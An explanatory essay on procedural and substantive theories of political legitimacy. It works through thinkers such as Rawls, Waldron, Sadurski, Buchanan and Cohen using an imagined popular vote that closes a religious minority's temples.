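# Procedural and substantive theories of political legitimacy

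## What legitimacy means and where the two families of theory look for it

Political legitimacy is the moral standing that makes it right for an institution to rule or for officials to enforce a decision. Theorists disagree about whether a properly made decision can lack legitimacy because of what it does. For example, a fairly elected parliament can pass a cruel law. On a procedural view, the law is legitimate because the right people made it in the right way and its opponents can try to repeal it after the next election. On a substantive view, some laws are illegitimate even when a fairly elected parliament passes them.

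Philosophers sort theories of legitimacy into two families. In procedural theories, a decision's legitimacy depends on how people made it, while in substantive theories it depends wholly or partly on the decision's content or effects. Questions of legitimacy arise for states, laws, elections and referendums, and more recently for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

### Legality, justice and authority

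In everyday speech, people often confuse legitimacy with three related ideas. One is legality, which means conformity with the law in force. Suppose a town council must give two weeks' notice before it introduces a parking charge, but gives only one. The charge is unlawful, even if most of the town wants it. Now suppose the law reserves every council seat for property owners. Even if the council gives proper notice and follows all the other rules, a tenant can still ask why property owners should set the charge for everybody. Citing the statute doesn't answer her, because she is objecting to the statute itself.

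Justice concerns whether people get what others owe them. A voter may think a new income tax takes far too much from low earners, vote against the government that introduced it, and still accept that the tax office is entitled to collect the money. Most theorists want to leave room for her position. John Rawls did so by treating legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that legitimate institutions may be unjust but just ones are always legitimate. Philip Pettit separates the two ideas further. For him, a state is just if its social order protects everyone from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a conqueror with excellent laws could run a just state without having the right to run it. Jean Hampton and Allen Buchanan instead tie the two ideas together,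 defining legitimacy as a minimal level of justice.

In *Institutional Legitimacy*, Adams takes up Buchanan's argument for why people need a standard weaker than justice. Institutions let people coordinate by giving them common rules to act on. But people disagree about justice, and if each of them supported only the institutions that matched their own idea of it and obstructed the rest, few institutions would last long enough to coordinate anything. People therefore need a less controversial test for which institutions to leave in place, and legitimacy is that test.

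Authority, the third related concept, is the power to change what other people ought to do. After a road accident, a man in a yellow jacket waves the traffic into the left lane. The drivers obey, so he has effective, or de facto, authority. If he is a police officer, his signal gives the drivers a new reason to move left, whereas a prankster's signal only seems to. Many philosophers think legitimacy is whatever the officer has and the prankster lacks. Others, including Rawls, connect it primarily with coercion and ask what could entitle some people to use force on others.

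### Legitimacy and legitimacy beliefs

Calling a government legitimate can also mean that its subjects believe it is entitled to rule. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word in this way. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) argued that habit, self-interest and personal loyalty do not reliably hold a system of rule together, and that this belief normally helps to do so. He named three pure forms of the belief, based on trust in legally enacted rules, in long-standing tradition, or in the exceptional gifts of a leader, which he called charisma. For sociology, legitimacy was only "the probability that to a relevant degree the appropriate attitudes will exist" and that people will act accordingly.

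Weber deliberately did not judge whether the believers were right. He listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his charismatic leaders, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. He did not treat obedience as proof of belief either, since people also submit out of opportunism or because they have no acceptable alternative.

Weber's subject is more clearly called legitimacy beliefs, or descriptive legitimacy. These are people's beliefs that a ruler or decision is rightful, whether or not it is, and opinion polls measure them. Legitimacy in the normative sense is the rightfulness itself. A ruler can easily have one without the other. A president who secretly steals an election may have the whole country's confidence but no right to govern it, and an honestly elected successor may face millions of people who wrongly think the count was rigged.

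Some theorists think this separation is too sharp. The British political theorist David Beetham proposed that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people under it, whether or not they feel content. People's beliefs can also be evidence of whether an institution is legitimate. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has stressed that oppressed minorities often deny the legitimacy of the institutions over them because they correctly see that the social order is unjust. A survey that reported only the national majority's view would hide these answers, which are the most informative.

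### What follows if a decision is legitimate

If the unjust income tax is legitimate, the state may be permitted to take the money from the voter's wages. She may have a duty to pay even if no one forces her, and everyone, including people abroad, may have a duty not to sabotage the tax office. Theorists disagree about which of these follow from legitimacy.

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, finds little agreement on what the right to rule includes beyond a permission to coerce. That permission alone places no duty on voters. A post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians argues that permission to coerce and power to create a duty to obey are logically independent. Its example is a theory of "pacifist democracy," in which everyone could owe obedience to a council that had no right to use force on anyone.

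Most philosophers expect legitimacy to include more than permission to rule. Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, adopts what she and others treat as the mainstream assumption, that legitimate rule creates duties to obey. Philosophers usually call such a duty content-independent, meaning that people should do what the law directs because the law directs it, whether or not they would have chosen the same rule. On Adams's much less demanding account, a legitimate institution has only a right to function without coercive interference. Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, argues that a legitimate ruler has the power to change people's moral position, so they are liable to such changes but do not always have a duty to comply. On his view, a protester can concede that an unjust law is legitimate and still be justified in breaking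 it.

These differences affect what a procedural theorist is committed to when a fair vote produces a terrible law. In the weakest sense, calling the law legitimate means that officials do no wrong in enforcing it. In the mainstream sense, it means that the law's victims do wrong if they disobey, which is much harder to accept.

### What each family asks for

A procedural theory need not be democratic. Strict rules of royal succession are a procedure, and so is the consent that the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke required for political authority to pass from individuals to the state. But modern versions mostly concern democracy, and they usually start from disagreement. Citizens who differ over taxes or schools have no agreed way to judge whose policy is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes Peter Singer's argument that each person who insists on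 his own policy in shared matters is in effect claiming to be dictator. An equal say is a compromise in which everybody gives up that claim to the same extent.

Substantive theories start from the fact that rulers hold power over other people. On this view, such power is justified only by what it does for the rights and interests of the people under it, so a fair vote among the rulers does not justify imprisoning someone for her religion. The rights at stake are usually basic rights, which a theory treats as owed to everyone whatever a majority prefers, such as freedom of worship and speech, a fair trial and the vote.

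| Family | Criterion | A government or decision fails it when |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Equal vote | some people's ballots weigh more than others' |
| Procedural | Inclusion | people who must live under the decision have no say in it |
| Procedural | Free debate | opponents cannot speak, publish or organise |
| Procedural | Honest count | officials alter or discard votes |
| Procedural | Reasons given | the winners offer the losers no public justification |
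| Procedural | Chance to reverse | the losers cannot reopen the question later |
| Procedural | Accountability | nobody can call office holders to answer for what they did |
| Substantive | Basic rights | it takes away worship, speech, fair trial or the vote |
| Substantive | Minimal justice | it does grave injustice to some group |
| Substantive | Common good | it serves office holders or a faction at everyone else's expense |
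| Substantive | Effective problem-solving | it leaves serious shared problems, such as mass unemployment, untouched |
| Substantive | Better than alternatives | a feasible alternative would clearly do better |

Few theorists use the whole of either list, and some pick from both. Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed three tests for global institutions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, an institution must not contribute to grave injustices, must have no obvious alternative that would perform better, and must meet the procedural requirement of respecting its own guidelines and procedures.

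The vote and free speech matter in both procedural and substantive theories, because they are parts of any democratic procedure and also rights that people may claim for their own sake. A law that strips some citizens of the vote therefore conflicts with both kinds of theory, while a law that closes their temples may conflict only with substantive theories.

Procedural criteria have the practical advantage that people can usually check them. Observers can watch a vote count, but whether a policy served the common good may stay in dispute for decades, and a standard that nobody can apply is a poor way to settle disagreements. Fabienne Peter makes a related objection to theories that tie legitimacy directly to the correct answer. In her example, which Prendergast retells, Parliament makes a series of haphazard decisions and ends up cancelling Britain's departure from the European Union. This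 happens to be the correct decision, although nobody at the time is in a position to know it. Such a theory must call the decision legitimate, which Peter counts against the theory.

Brinkmann answers with his own example. A working-class student of colour at an elite college meets constant, subtle discrimination from tutors and classmates. His work suffers and he drops out, and everyone, including him, concludes that he lacked the talent. The people around him, even a well-meaning dean, may be unable to see the injustice. Brinkmann argues that because injustice can destroy legitimacy, legitimacy can be just as hard to see. This argument has force only against those who accept that injustice can destroy legitimacy, which a strict proceduralist would deny.

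### A limit and a goal

"Substantive" covers two ideas that can conflict. One is a limit that no decision may cross, and the other is a result that a government should produce as much of as it can. A government that floods a village without compensating the villagers, in order to build a dam that brings electricity to a million homes, may do very well if judged by results. If the villagers' rights to their homes are a limit, it fails however many homes get electricity. A government that respects every right but lets the country's roads and hospitals fall apart stays within the limits but does badly on results.

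Theories that judge legitimacy by results alone have faced the same objection for two centuries. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that a law's legitimacy depends on whether it contributes to the citizens' happiness. Critics replied that a law could then be legitimate even if it took away some people's rights, as long as it made others happy enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes internal limits on democratic authority, which arise from the democratic process or the principles behind it, from external limits, which arise from some independent value. If an assembly takes the vote away from some of its citizens, it attacks the equality that gave its decisions their force, and the reasons for obeying it disappear or at least become much weaker. A theorist who cares only about fair procedure can therefore still rule out some laws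 because of their content, provided the limit is internal. An external limit has to be weighed against the duty to obey. When a democracy votes for an unjust war, for example, a citizen may have a duty to respect the vote but a weightier duty to refuse to fight. One of the main disputes is how far internal limits extend, and whether they cover matters such as religion and art as well as political rights.

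### Pure proceduralism, instrumentalism and mixed theories

Pure proceduralism is the view that legitimacy depends only on procedure, so any result of a proper procedure is legitimate. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, who himself accepts limits on what assemblies may decide, summed it up in the sentence "The results are made legitimate by being the results of the procedure." If a vote follows a year of censorship, or officials turn away half the voters, the procedure is not proper, and a pure proceduralist can reject the result without considering its content. The view therefore depends heavily on what counts as proper. Someone who counted a vote as proper only if no voter wished to harm a minority would be relying on a view about which results are acceptable.

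Instrumentalism is the opposite extreme: procedures are justified only by the results they tend to produce. According to Oberdiek's (2025) review, Brinkmann's *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy* (2024) defends the claim that political power is justified to the extent that it promotes justice effectively. Consent and democracy have value in so far as they help promote justice, but they do not justify power in their own right. Instrumentalists can support democracy on evidence such as Amartya Sen's finding that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. They can also reject it, as Plato did, if they think the wise would govern better than the crowd.

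Instrumentalism is only one kind of substantive theory. Someone who thinks that elected majorities should decide nearly everything because each citizen deserves an equal say, but that they may never interfere with freedom of worship, holds a substantive theory but is not an instrumentalist.

A mixed theory of legitimacy requires both a proper procedure and an acceptable result. Locke held an early version, in which a government needed consent to be set up but lost its right to rule, despite that consent, if it overstepped natural law. Applbaum's book *Legitimacy* presents a current one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he requires a democratic government to satisfy principles of liberty, equality and agency, under which citizens need a full set of basic rights and adequate and equal power to choose who governs.

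Mixed theories match the way most people talk about governments, but somebody has to decide whether a result is acceptable. If the majority decides, requiring an acceptable result does little to limit its power. Many countries give this decision to judges through judicial review, a court's power to strike down a law or popular vote that conflicts with a constitution or with rights. People can then question the legitimacy of the court's ruling too.

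Theorists also disagree about why any of these criteria should count. Peter (2020), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, sorts theories by whether legitimacy rests on the will of citizens, on well-justified beliefs about what to do, or on the facts about what to do, and she notes that this division cuts across the one between procedure and substance. For example, two people can both insist on a fair vote, one because citizens' wills deserve respect and the other because large electorates tend to get things right. They will disagree about the vote's legitimacy when the electorate gets something badly wrong.

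### Input and output

Political scientists often use another pair of terms, input and output legitimacy. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf took "input" and "output" from systems theory in a 1970 book, which, according to Frankfurter Hefte's *Interdependent and Bogged Down*, made the distinction familiar to a wider specialist public. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, links the terms to phrases from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy is "government by the people", in which decisions stem from citizens' own preferences. Output legitimacy is "government for the people", in which decisions solve shared problems and do not abuse anyone. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process between the two, such as its openness and accountability.

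Scharpf's distinction between input and output only partly matches the one between procedure and substance. The two match in simple cases. An election is input and procedure, and a fall in unemployment is output and substance. But Scharpf gives output both a positive side and a negative side, and the negative side concerns what governments must not do. It includes constitutional rights, independent courts and other checks that protect minorities and individuals from the majority. He also includes public debate and the accountability of office holders because they discourage self-serving policy, although the table above lists both as procedural. In his scheme, output legitimacy therefore covers more than economic performance, and a court that blocks a popular law can add to it.

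The overlap also fails in the other direction. Scharpf thinks that majority rule can rest on input alone only if the majority already cares about the minority's welfare, which is a condition on what voters want, not on how votes are counted.

### A single decision and the system behind it

People may question the legitimacy of a constitution, a government or a single law. Philosophers sometimes call the legitimacy of a single law micro-legitimacy, and Brinkmann doubts that it has any straightforward relationship to the legitimacy of the constitution or government. A dictator's fire brigade may rightly break down a door to put out a fire, and a sound democracy may pass a law that nobody should enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy allows for the second case when it describes an assembly that crosses a limit as losing its authority "in that instance", which leaves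 its earlier decisions in force.

Much apparent disagreement over legitimacy comes from confusing the legitimacy of a political system with that of a particular law. After a contested referendum, one side might say that the constitution is good and officials ran the vote fairly, while the other objects that the new law persecutes people. Both may be right. They disagree only if the first side infers that the law must be legitimate because the system is, or the second infers that the system has lost its legitimacy because of the law.

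The second inference must sometimes be sound, since a government that does enough wrong loses its right to govern. Nobody has a convincing account of how much is enough. A contributor to a symposium on Bleeding Heart Libertarians argues that the right to rule, like many rights, includes some right to do wrong, so a few unjustified acts cannot show that a government has lost it. He suggests that the injustices may have to be many, or severe, or meet some other condition, but admits that we do not know.

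A political system can also be objectionable when none of its individual decisions is. A persistent minority is a group that loses vote after vote because the same majority forms against it. Indigenous peoples in rich countries have often been in this position. Each vote may be honest and open, and the majority may mean well and have a sincere view of how to treat the group. Christiano argues that the pattern still publicly treats the group as inferiors, and so undermines the assembly's authority, at least over them.

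## An imagined vote that takes away a minority's freedom of worship

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 100,000 belong to a minority faith. Its parliament drafts a law that would close the faith's temples and puts it to a popular vote. Every adult may vote, both sides campaign freely, and officials count the ballots honestly. Turnout is 80% among both the minority and everyone else, so 80,000 members of the minority and 720,000 other people vote. All 80,000 vote against the law, as do 288,000 (40%) of the others. The remaining 432,000 vote in favour, and the law passes by 432,000 to 368,000, or 54% to 46%.

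The law would have passed by 432,000 to 388,000 even if all 100,000 members of the minority had voted. The rest of the country was divided, and the law would have failed if 32,001 of its supporters had voted against it instead. The totals don't show how much the result matters to each voter. A man who finds the temples ugly has one vote, the same as a woman who has prayed in one every day since she was a child.

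### How the vote does on each list of criteria

The vote does well on the procedural criteria. Every ballot had the same weight, all adults subject to the law could vote, opponents spoke and published freely, and the count was honest. The losers can reopen the question because they keep the vote and free speech, although they will have to organise without the buildings where many of them used to meet. Nobody can dismiss the electorate, but the members of parliament who drafted the law and the minister who enforces it must still face the voters.

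Whether the winners gave the losers a public justification depends on the reasons they gave. If they campaigned on fire safety, arguing that the temples are old wooden buildings with one exit each and that people will die in them, opponents can inspect the buildings, dispute the figures or offer to add doors. If they campaigned on the claim that the minority worships a false god, its members cannot accept that reason without giving up their faith. A strict proceduralist can say that the winners did their duty either way, because they stated their reasons openly. Anyone who demands a reason that the losers could accept has already begun to judge the law by its content. From here on, suppose that the campaign was about the false god.

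The law does badly on the substantive criteria. It takes away freedom of worship, which is on every usual list of basic rights, and does so to only one group, so it is hard to deny that the group suffers a grave injustice. The law serves one part of the country at another's expense. It solves no shared problem, and leaving the temples open would be obviously better.

### The argument from disagreement

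The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* that the people or their representatives should decide disputed questions about rights.

1. People disagree about which rights everyone has and what those rights require. They can do so in good faith, because the questions are hard, so nobody should assume that opponents are merely selfish.
2. On some of these questions the society needs a common decision, even though people will go on disagreeing.
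3. They cannot choose a way of deciding by looking for the one that gives the right results, because they disagree about which results are right. A libertarian would want whatever procedure best protected free markets, and a social democrat would want one that favoured redistribution.
4. People have rights because they can think responsibly about how their own interests stand against other people's. A procedure that gave some people's judgement less weight would treat them as if they lacked this ability.
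5. So everyone has a right to take part in the decision on equal terms, which Waldron calls "the right of rights", and once they have done so the majority's answer stands.

A coin toss would also treat everybody alike, but it would take no account of what anybody thought.

Many people would not let any vote take away freedom of worship. Waldron replies that a community can rule out such a vote only if it has already taken a side in the dispute over that right, and that the right must have been open to decision before it did so. He therefore thinks that everything on which people disagree in good faith is "up for grabs", and that anyone who wants to live under self-government has to accept this.

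He also answers a member of the minority who says that no vote can be legitimate in a country without freedom of worship. Even if she is right, the temples were still open on the day of the vote, so by her own standard the conditions for a legitimate vote were as good as they could be. Her complaint applies only to decisions made after the temples close, and it applies to all of them, including budgets, court rulings and even a later vote to reopen the temples.

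Waldron's own example differs from the temple law in a way that weakens the argument here. He imagines a community in which everybody has a certain right and a majority votes to restrict or abolish it, so the people who vote for the change lose the right too. In the temple vote, 432,000 people gave up nothing and 100,000 lost the places where they worship.

The difference matters because of an old maxim, often cited by critics of majority rule, that nobody should be a judge in their own case. Waldron thinks the maxim is out of place when a whole community settles the rights of all its members, but he allows that it may apply when one faction judges its own interests against another's. He could add that the wrong in such cases is shutting the other side out, and that the minority took part here, casting a tenth of the votes on a question about its own temples.

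Waldron criticises the pure proceduralist's nonchalance about individual rights, and accepts that no majority decision could be legitimate in a community that failed to respect certain of them. Free speech and freedom of association are his obvious examples. He is less sure about Ronald Dworkin's argument that people can keep their self-respect as members of a community only if it does not try to dictate their fundamental ethical convictions. If Dworkin is right, freedom of worship must also be one of these rights. So although Waldron's main argument favours the majority on the temple law, his exceptions may favour the minority.

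A pure proceduralist, who makes no such exceptions, will say that the law is unjust but legitimate. Its opponents may call it an outrage, march against it and campaign to repeal it, and they need to win over only 32,001 voters to succeed. John Locke, as Waldron describes him, allowed opponents more. He thought a legislature could be both supreme and limited, with no institution above it to enforce the limits. Citizens had to judge for themselves whether it had overstepped them, and if it had, they were entitled to disobey and, in the last resort, to rebel.

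### Sadurski's objection to extra tests

A mixed theory would keep the vote and add a test of values. In *Law's Legitimacy and 'Democracy-Plus'* (2006), the legal theorist Wojciech Sadurski argues that such tests achieve much less than their supporters hope.

One version of the test requires citizens to vote on their moral values, not their private interests. Sadurski thinks this demand is nearly empty, because people already vote on their values on questions such as abortion or capital punishment. The same is true of the temple vote, since most of the law's supporters gain nothing from it and sincerely think they are defending true religion. Telling them to vote on their values would not change their votes, and telling them to vote on the right values would restart the argument about which values are right.

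The other version limits what laws may contain, usually through a list of constitutional rights. Sadurski objects that people who disagree about a law will have the same disagreement about how to interpret the list. People who agree that there is a right to life disagree over whether it forbids or requires helping a terminally ill patient who asks to die, and people who agree on free speech disagree over whether it rules out limits on paid political advertising. A supporter of the temple law could likewise say that he respects freedom of worship, since nobody has stopped the minority from believing or from praying at home, and a right to worship is not a right to a building. If a court rejects his reading, the country has added a step to its procedure. On Sadurski's view, the outcome is still legitimate because of the procedure, not because somebody has put the correct values into it.

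Sadurski separates legitimacy from the duty to obey, so he can allow for a worshipper who, like Applbaum's protester, calls the law legitimate and breaks it anyway. Nobody could describe her position that way if a law had to be morally right to be legitimate.

However, Sadurski gives up the strict procedural view in the same article. He borrows a comparison from Rawls. If one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, the procedure guarantees a fair division. In gambling, the only standard for a fair result is that the players followed the rules. Democracy differs from both because it makes good results more likely without guaranteeing them, and people can recognise a bad result. Sadurski says that if a majority deprived an ethnic minority of its fundamental rights, the outcome would be illegitimate because it would conflict with the values that justify democracy.

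His example would describe the temple law if it said "religious" instead of "ethnic". He similarly argues that if the best justification for a law comes from a sectarian creed, people outside that creed have no rational reason to recognise the law as legitimate. So his objection to extra tests is strong where people dispute what a right requires, as with political advertising, and weak where a law takes the core of a right away from one group. Somebody still has to decide which kind of case the temple law is. The supporter who says that people can pray at home will deny that the law takes away the core of a right, but that argument would also allow the state to close every place of worship in the country, including the supporter's own.

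### The argument from rights

Rawls starts from the fact that citizens of a democracy use force on one another. When the police padlock a temple, they act in the name of all citizens, including the worshippers they shut out. Rawls asks what reasons could justify this to the worshippers. A reason that depends on one religion cannot, because free people will always disagree about religion.

Rawls's answer is the liberal principle of legitimacy. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, political power is legitimate only if rulers exercise it under a constitution, written or unwritten, whose essentials all reasonable and rational citizens can endorse "in the light of their common human reason". As a rough check, Rawls suggested asking whether an argument for a law could appear in a supreme court's written opinion. An argument about fire safety could appear there, but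 an argument that someone's god is false could not.

The principle applies mainly to the constitution and other basic questions, so it doesn't give a veto to a voter who hates the income tax. The temple case leaves open whether the constitution protects freedom of worship. If it does, the law is unconstitutional. If the constitution leaves religion to ordinary majorities, a believer can ask why she should ever have endorsed an arrangement that lets her neighbours close her temple by majority vote. The constitution is then at fault as well as the law, which also puts the legitimacy of the country's harmless laws in doubt, because they depend on the same constitution.

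Philosophers read the principle in several ways, and the temple law does not fail on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three:

- On the most common reading, all reasonable people must be able to share the substantive reasons for a use of force. The law fails, since its supporters' reason is a religious one.
- On a procedural reading, it is enough that they can share the reasons for the procedure. If everyone can endorse majority voting, the law may pass.
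- On a convergence reading, everyone must be able to accept the decision itself, though each may have different reasons. The law fails, because a worshipper has no reason of any kind to accept it.

Rawls's theory of justice includes liberty of conscience among the basic liberties, so he would not have considered the right to vote alone to be enough.

The weak point in Rawls's principle is the word "reasonable". Sadurski observes that what people could be expected to accept differs from what they do accept, and that a test based on the first can be manipulated. A supporter of the temple law could claim that any reasonable worshipper would recognize that her religion is false. Rawls's defenders would answer that this supporter has misunderstood the principle, because it is meant for people who disagree about religion and will continue to. That is a good answer, but it is a moral claim about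 how to treat people with other beliefs, and some of the 432,000 may reject it.

Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, spells out the minimal standard of justice that he ties to legitimacy. His conditions concern whoever wields political power, meaning whoever tries to hold a monopoly on making, applying and enforcing law in a territory. Such a ruler is legitimate only if it

- does a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone it rules;
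- protects them by means that themselves respect those rights; and
- did not gain power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler.

Where citizens are able to authorise their government democratically, Buchanan requires that too.

These conditions rest on a limited moral obligation that Buchanan thinks everyone has, to help ensure that all people have institutions that protect their basic human rights. This duty is so basic that people have no right against being forced to do what it requires, so a government that protects everyone's basic rights can justify the force it uses. When the government closes the temples, it uses force to take away a basic right, and this justification no longer applies. It isn't enough that 900,000 adults keep their freedom, because the government must protect the basic rights of everyone it rules.

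The law's effect on the legitimacy of the government as a whole is less clear. Buchanan's conditions apply to rulers, not single laws, and "a credible job" leaves room for some failures. A government that protects life, fair trials and the vote for all its citizens but closes one faith's temples may still pass overall. Someone could use his reasoning to deny that anyone may enforce this law, without concluding that nobody has to pay taxes.

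Waldron agrees with rights theorists that democracy and individual rights rest on the same respect for people's moral judgement, and this gives the rights theorists their strongest argument. The procedural argument holds that a worshipper's vote should count as much as anyone else's because she is capable of judging for herself what is right. But she exercises that ability in deciding how to worship at least as much as in voting. A majority that closes her temple because it thinks her religion false overrides her judgement where it matters most to her, yet tells her to accept the result because the vote respected her judgement. No one can reasonably ask her to accept a procedure that allows this.

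A proceduralist can reply that the law's supporters also have judgements, and that ignoring 432,000 of them is disrespectful too. But the two losses are unequal, because if the law fails, its supporters lose a say over how other people worship but can still worship as they please.

### Do people agree about procedures?

The argument from disagreement would be stronger if people disagreed about rights but agreed about fair procedures. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought such agreement about procedures was possible. He held that everyone may reasonably insist on being heard, but that it is fanatical to insist on winning. Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, argues that disagreement threatens agreement about procedures as much as agreement about rights.

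Cohen uses an example much like the temple law. In a religiously divided country, everyone agrees to settle disputes democratically, and then a constitutional amendment makes Sunday worship compulsory. It bars nobody from office, and its opponents keep the vote and free speech, so they can argue for repeal. But some citizens belong to religions that require worship on another day, and they see this as an obligation, not a preference. Cohen asks how they could have consented to a process that might realistically produce such a rule. People will agree to be bound by votes more readily if certain matters cannot be put to a vote. So an agreement on procedure that leaves religion open to a vote is no easier to reach than one that protects it.

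A proceduralist might suggest requiring two thirds of the vote for laws on religion. The temple law would then have needed 533,334 votes and fallen 101,334 short. Cohen replies that anyone who calls the stricter rule fairer because it protects religious practice is relying on the importance of religious practice, which is a matter of substance.

Cohen then asks why people should insist on being heard at all. Part of his answer is that citizens have religious, moral and political convictions that give them compelling reasons to speak up about public affairs. The same convictions give them compelling reasons to worship, and to write and talk about much besides politics. Anyone who grants the minority a vote on these grounds therefore has grounds for granting it freedom of worship. Equal access to politics also limits the reasons people can offer one another in political debate. People who agree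 that everyone may take part as an equal contradict that agreement if they argue that one group's interests should count for less.

Cohen agrees that everyone sometimes accepts a bad decision because the process was fair. This shows that fair procedure is an important value, but not that it is the only fundamental one.

However, Cohen concludes only that if people with very different beliefs can agree on a democratic procedure, they can also agree on protecting worship. A nihilist could accept this link and conclude that people can agree on neither. Cohen removes a reason for thinking that procedures are easier to agree on than rights, but he does not show that the 432,000 already accept the minority's right, or ever will.

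Waldron can concede most of this, because his argument does not depend on agreement about procedures. He says that people seem to disagree about constitutions at every level. They still have to settle things, and appeals cannot go on forever, so some person or institution must have the final say. In his view, people may use majority voting even to decide whether to keep using it, simply because that procedure is "the one we are stuck with for the time being."

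This answers Cohen but does not show that the vote is legitimate. Waldron says that people may accept such a vote pragmatically without claiming that it is democratically legitimate. Someone must make the final decision about the temples, but making it does not give anyone the moral standing to close them. A king or a lottery could also settle the matter. To show that the final decision is legitimate, a proceduralist has to return to the claim that an equal vote respects everyone, which the worshippers dispute.

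Even the claim that the vote followed a proper procedure depends on contested values. An essay in Boston Review on books by Dworkin and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives the example of racist speech. Some people think a democratic debate requires a ban on such speech, and others think a ban would make the debate undemocratic. Nobody can judge whether the debate was properly democratic without taking a side on this question, which the debate itself is supposed to settle. The same problem would arise in the temple campaign if posters compared the minority to rats and the government let them stand. The imagined case stipulates that the debate was free, but a real country would have to decide whether it was.

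Waldron's argument also has a gap near its start. He claims that everyone should have an equal say where a common decision is needed, but he admits that people disagree about which issues need one. A country must have one rule about which side of the road to drive on. It does not obviously need one about whose god is real, since people can pray in different buildings indefinitely. Leaving the temples open is also a decision, as proceduralists can point out, because the police will have to protect them from arsonists. But that decision lets both groups live by their own judgement, while the temple law allows this only to one.

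### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the law passes with 90% of the vote, 720,000 to 80,000. Because the minority casts exactly a tenth of the ballots, every other voter must have supported the law. The larger margin doesn't change a pure proceduralist's judgment, because the law had a majority before, or a rights theorist's, because the worshippers lose the same freedom. But the prospect of repeal is now remote, because opponents need 320,001 converts, about ten times as many as before. A two-thirds rule would also no longer block the law.

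The split in the vote is also evidence about the society. Dworkin holds that a society is illegitimate if its majority shows contempt for a minority's needs. Waldron accepts that contempt on this scale could destroy the basis of political community, though he adds that kings and courts would then lack legitimacy too. A solid religious bloc does not prove contempt, but it is better evidence of it than a 60-40 split. A proceduralist who follows Waldron on this point may doubt the law more when 90% support it than when 54% do.

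In a second imagined vote, with the same numbers, the country decides something trivial, whether its new postage stamp should show a heron or an oak tree. All 80,000 minority voters prefer the oak, as do 288,000 others, and the heron wins by 432,000 to 368,000. Nobody on either side thinks this illegitimate. The procedure, the turnout and the losers are the same as in the temple vote, so a theorist who considers only the temple law illegitimate must be judging by content. A pure proceduralist has to treat the two votes as equally legitimate, but can still say that the temple law is far worse and that people have far stronger reasons to fight it.

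In the last variation, the temple law passes with 54% of the vote, and a month later a general seizes power and reopens the temples by decree. Waldron discusses a milder example, in which the British are debating proportional representation and the Queen imposes a new voting system. Waldron argues that even if her system is more democratic than the old one, the country has settled a question about democracy undemocratically, and its people have lost some self-government. The general's decree has the same defect. Nobody voted on it, nobody can vote him out, and his next decree may close the temples again or close everyone's places of worship.

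Most rights theorists can object to the general's rule, though not to what he ordered. One of Buchanan's conditions excludes rulers who wrongly depose a legitimate government. The general might answer that the government lost its legitimacy when it closed the temples. He would still fail the requirement of democratic authorisation, since the country can plainly hold an honest election. An instrumentalist has a weaker objection if the general's rule produces more justice than the voters would.

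The worshippers can go back to their temples without relying on the general. If the rights theorists are correct, nobody had the standing to shut them out, and they were free to worship there before he signed anything.

| Case | Pure proceduralist | Rights-based theorist | Mixed theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temple law, 54% in favour | Legitimate but unjust | Illegitimate | Illegitimate: proper vote, unacceptable result |
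| Temple law, 90% in favour | Legitimate but unjust | Illegitimate | Illegitimate, for the same reason |
| Stamp law, 54% in favour | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| General reopens the temples | Illegitimate | Right decision, but the general has no right to rule | Illegitimate: acceptable result, no proper procedure |

### What officials and citizens may do

"Legitimate" permits different things depending on whether it includes a duty to obey, so the verdicts on the temple law divide into three.

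| Verdict on the temple law | Officials | Worshippers | Other citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, with a duty to obey (the mainstream assumption) | May close the temples and punish people who reopen them | May protest and campaign for repeal, but must stay out of the temples | May join the campaign, but must not help anyone break the law |
| Legitimate, without an automatic duty to obey (Sadurski's use of the word) | May close the temples | May campaign, and may also refuse to comply if their moral reasons are strong enough | May support them in both |
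| Illegitimate (the usual reading of Rawls; Buchanan's reasoning) | May not use force to close the temples | May go on using the temples, though they may have other reasons to comply, such as fear of prison | May help them, and may press officials to refuse |

The last two rows differ little in practice for worshippers. In both, a woman who slips into her temple at night may be doing nothing wrong, but the rows differ on how she should regard the policeman who stops her. If the law is legitimate in Sadurski's sense, she and the policeman can both be acting properly, and she has no complaint against him personally. If it is illegitimate, he is using force on her that nobody had the right to authorise, and the 432,000 votes do not justify it.

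## Deciding by coin toss: whether a fair procedure is enough

A pure proceduralist calls the temple law legitimate because the vote was fair. But a coin toss would also be fair. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines a country that replaces its votes with coin tosses. Parties put forward proposals as usual, and on polling day an official tosses a coin. Everyone has an equal chance of changing the result, because that chance is zero for everyone. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund wrote, "Nothing could be fairer". Yet few people would let a coin decide whether their neighbours may worship.

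Most people would not mind if a coin toss chose between the heron and the oak for the new stamp, but they would mind if it settled the temple question. The toss is equally fair in both cases, so fairness can't explain the difference. Estlund argues that the temple question has better and worse answers, and that people want a procedure with some tendency to find the better ones.

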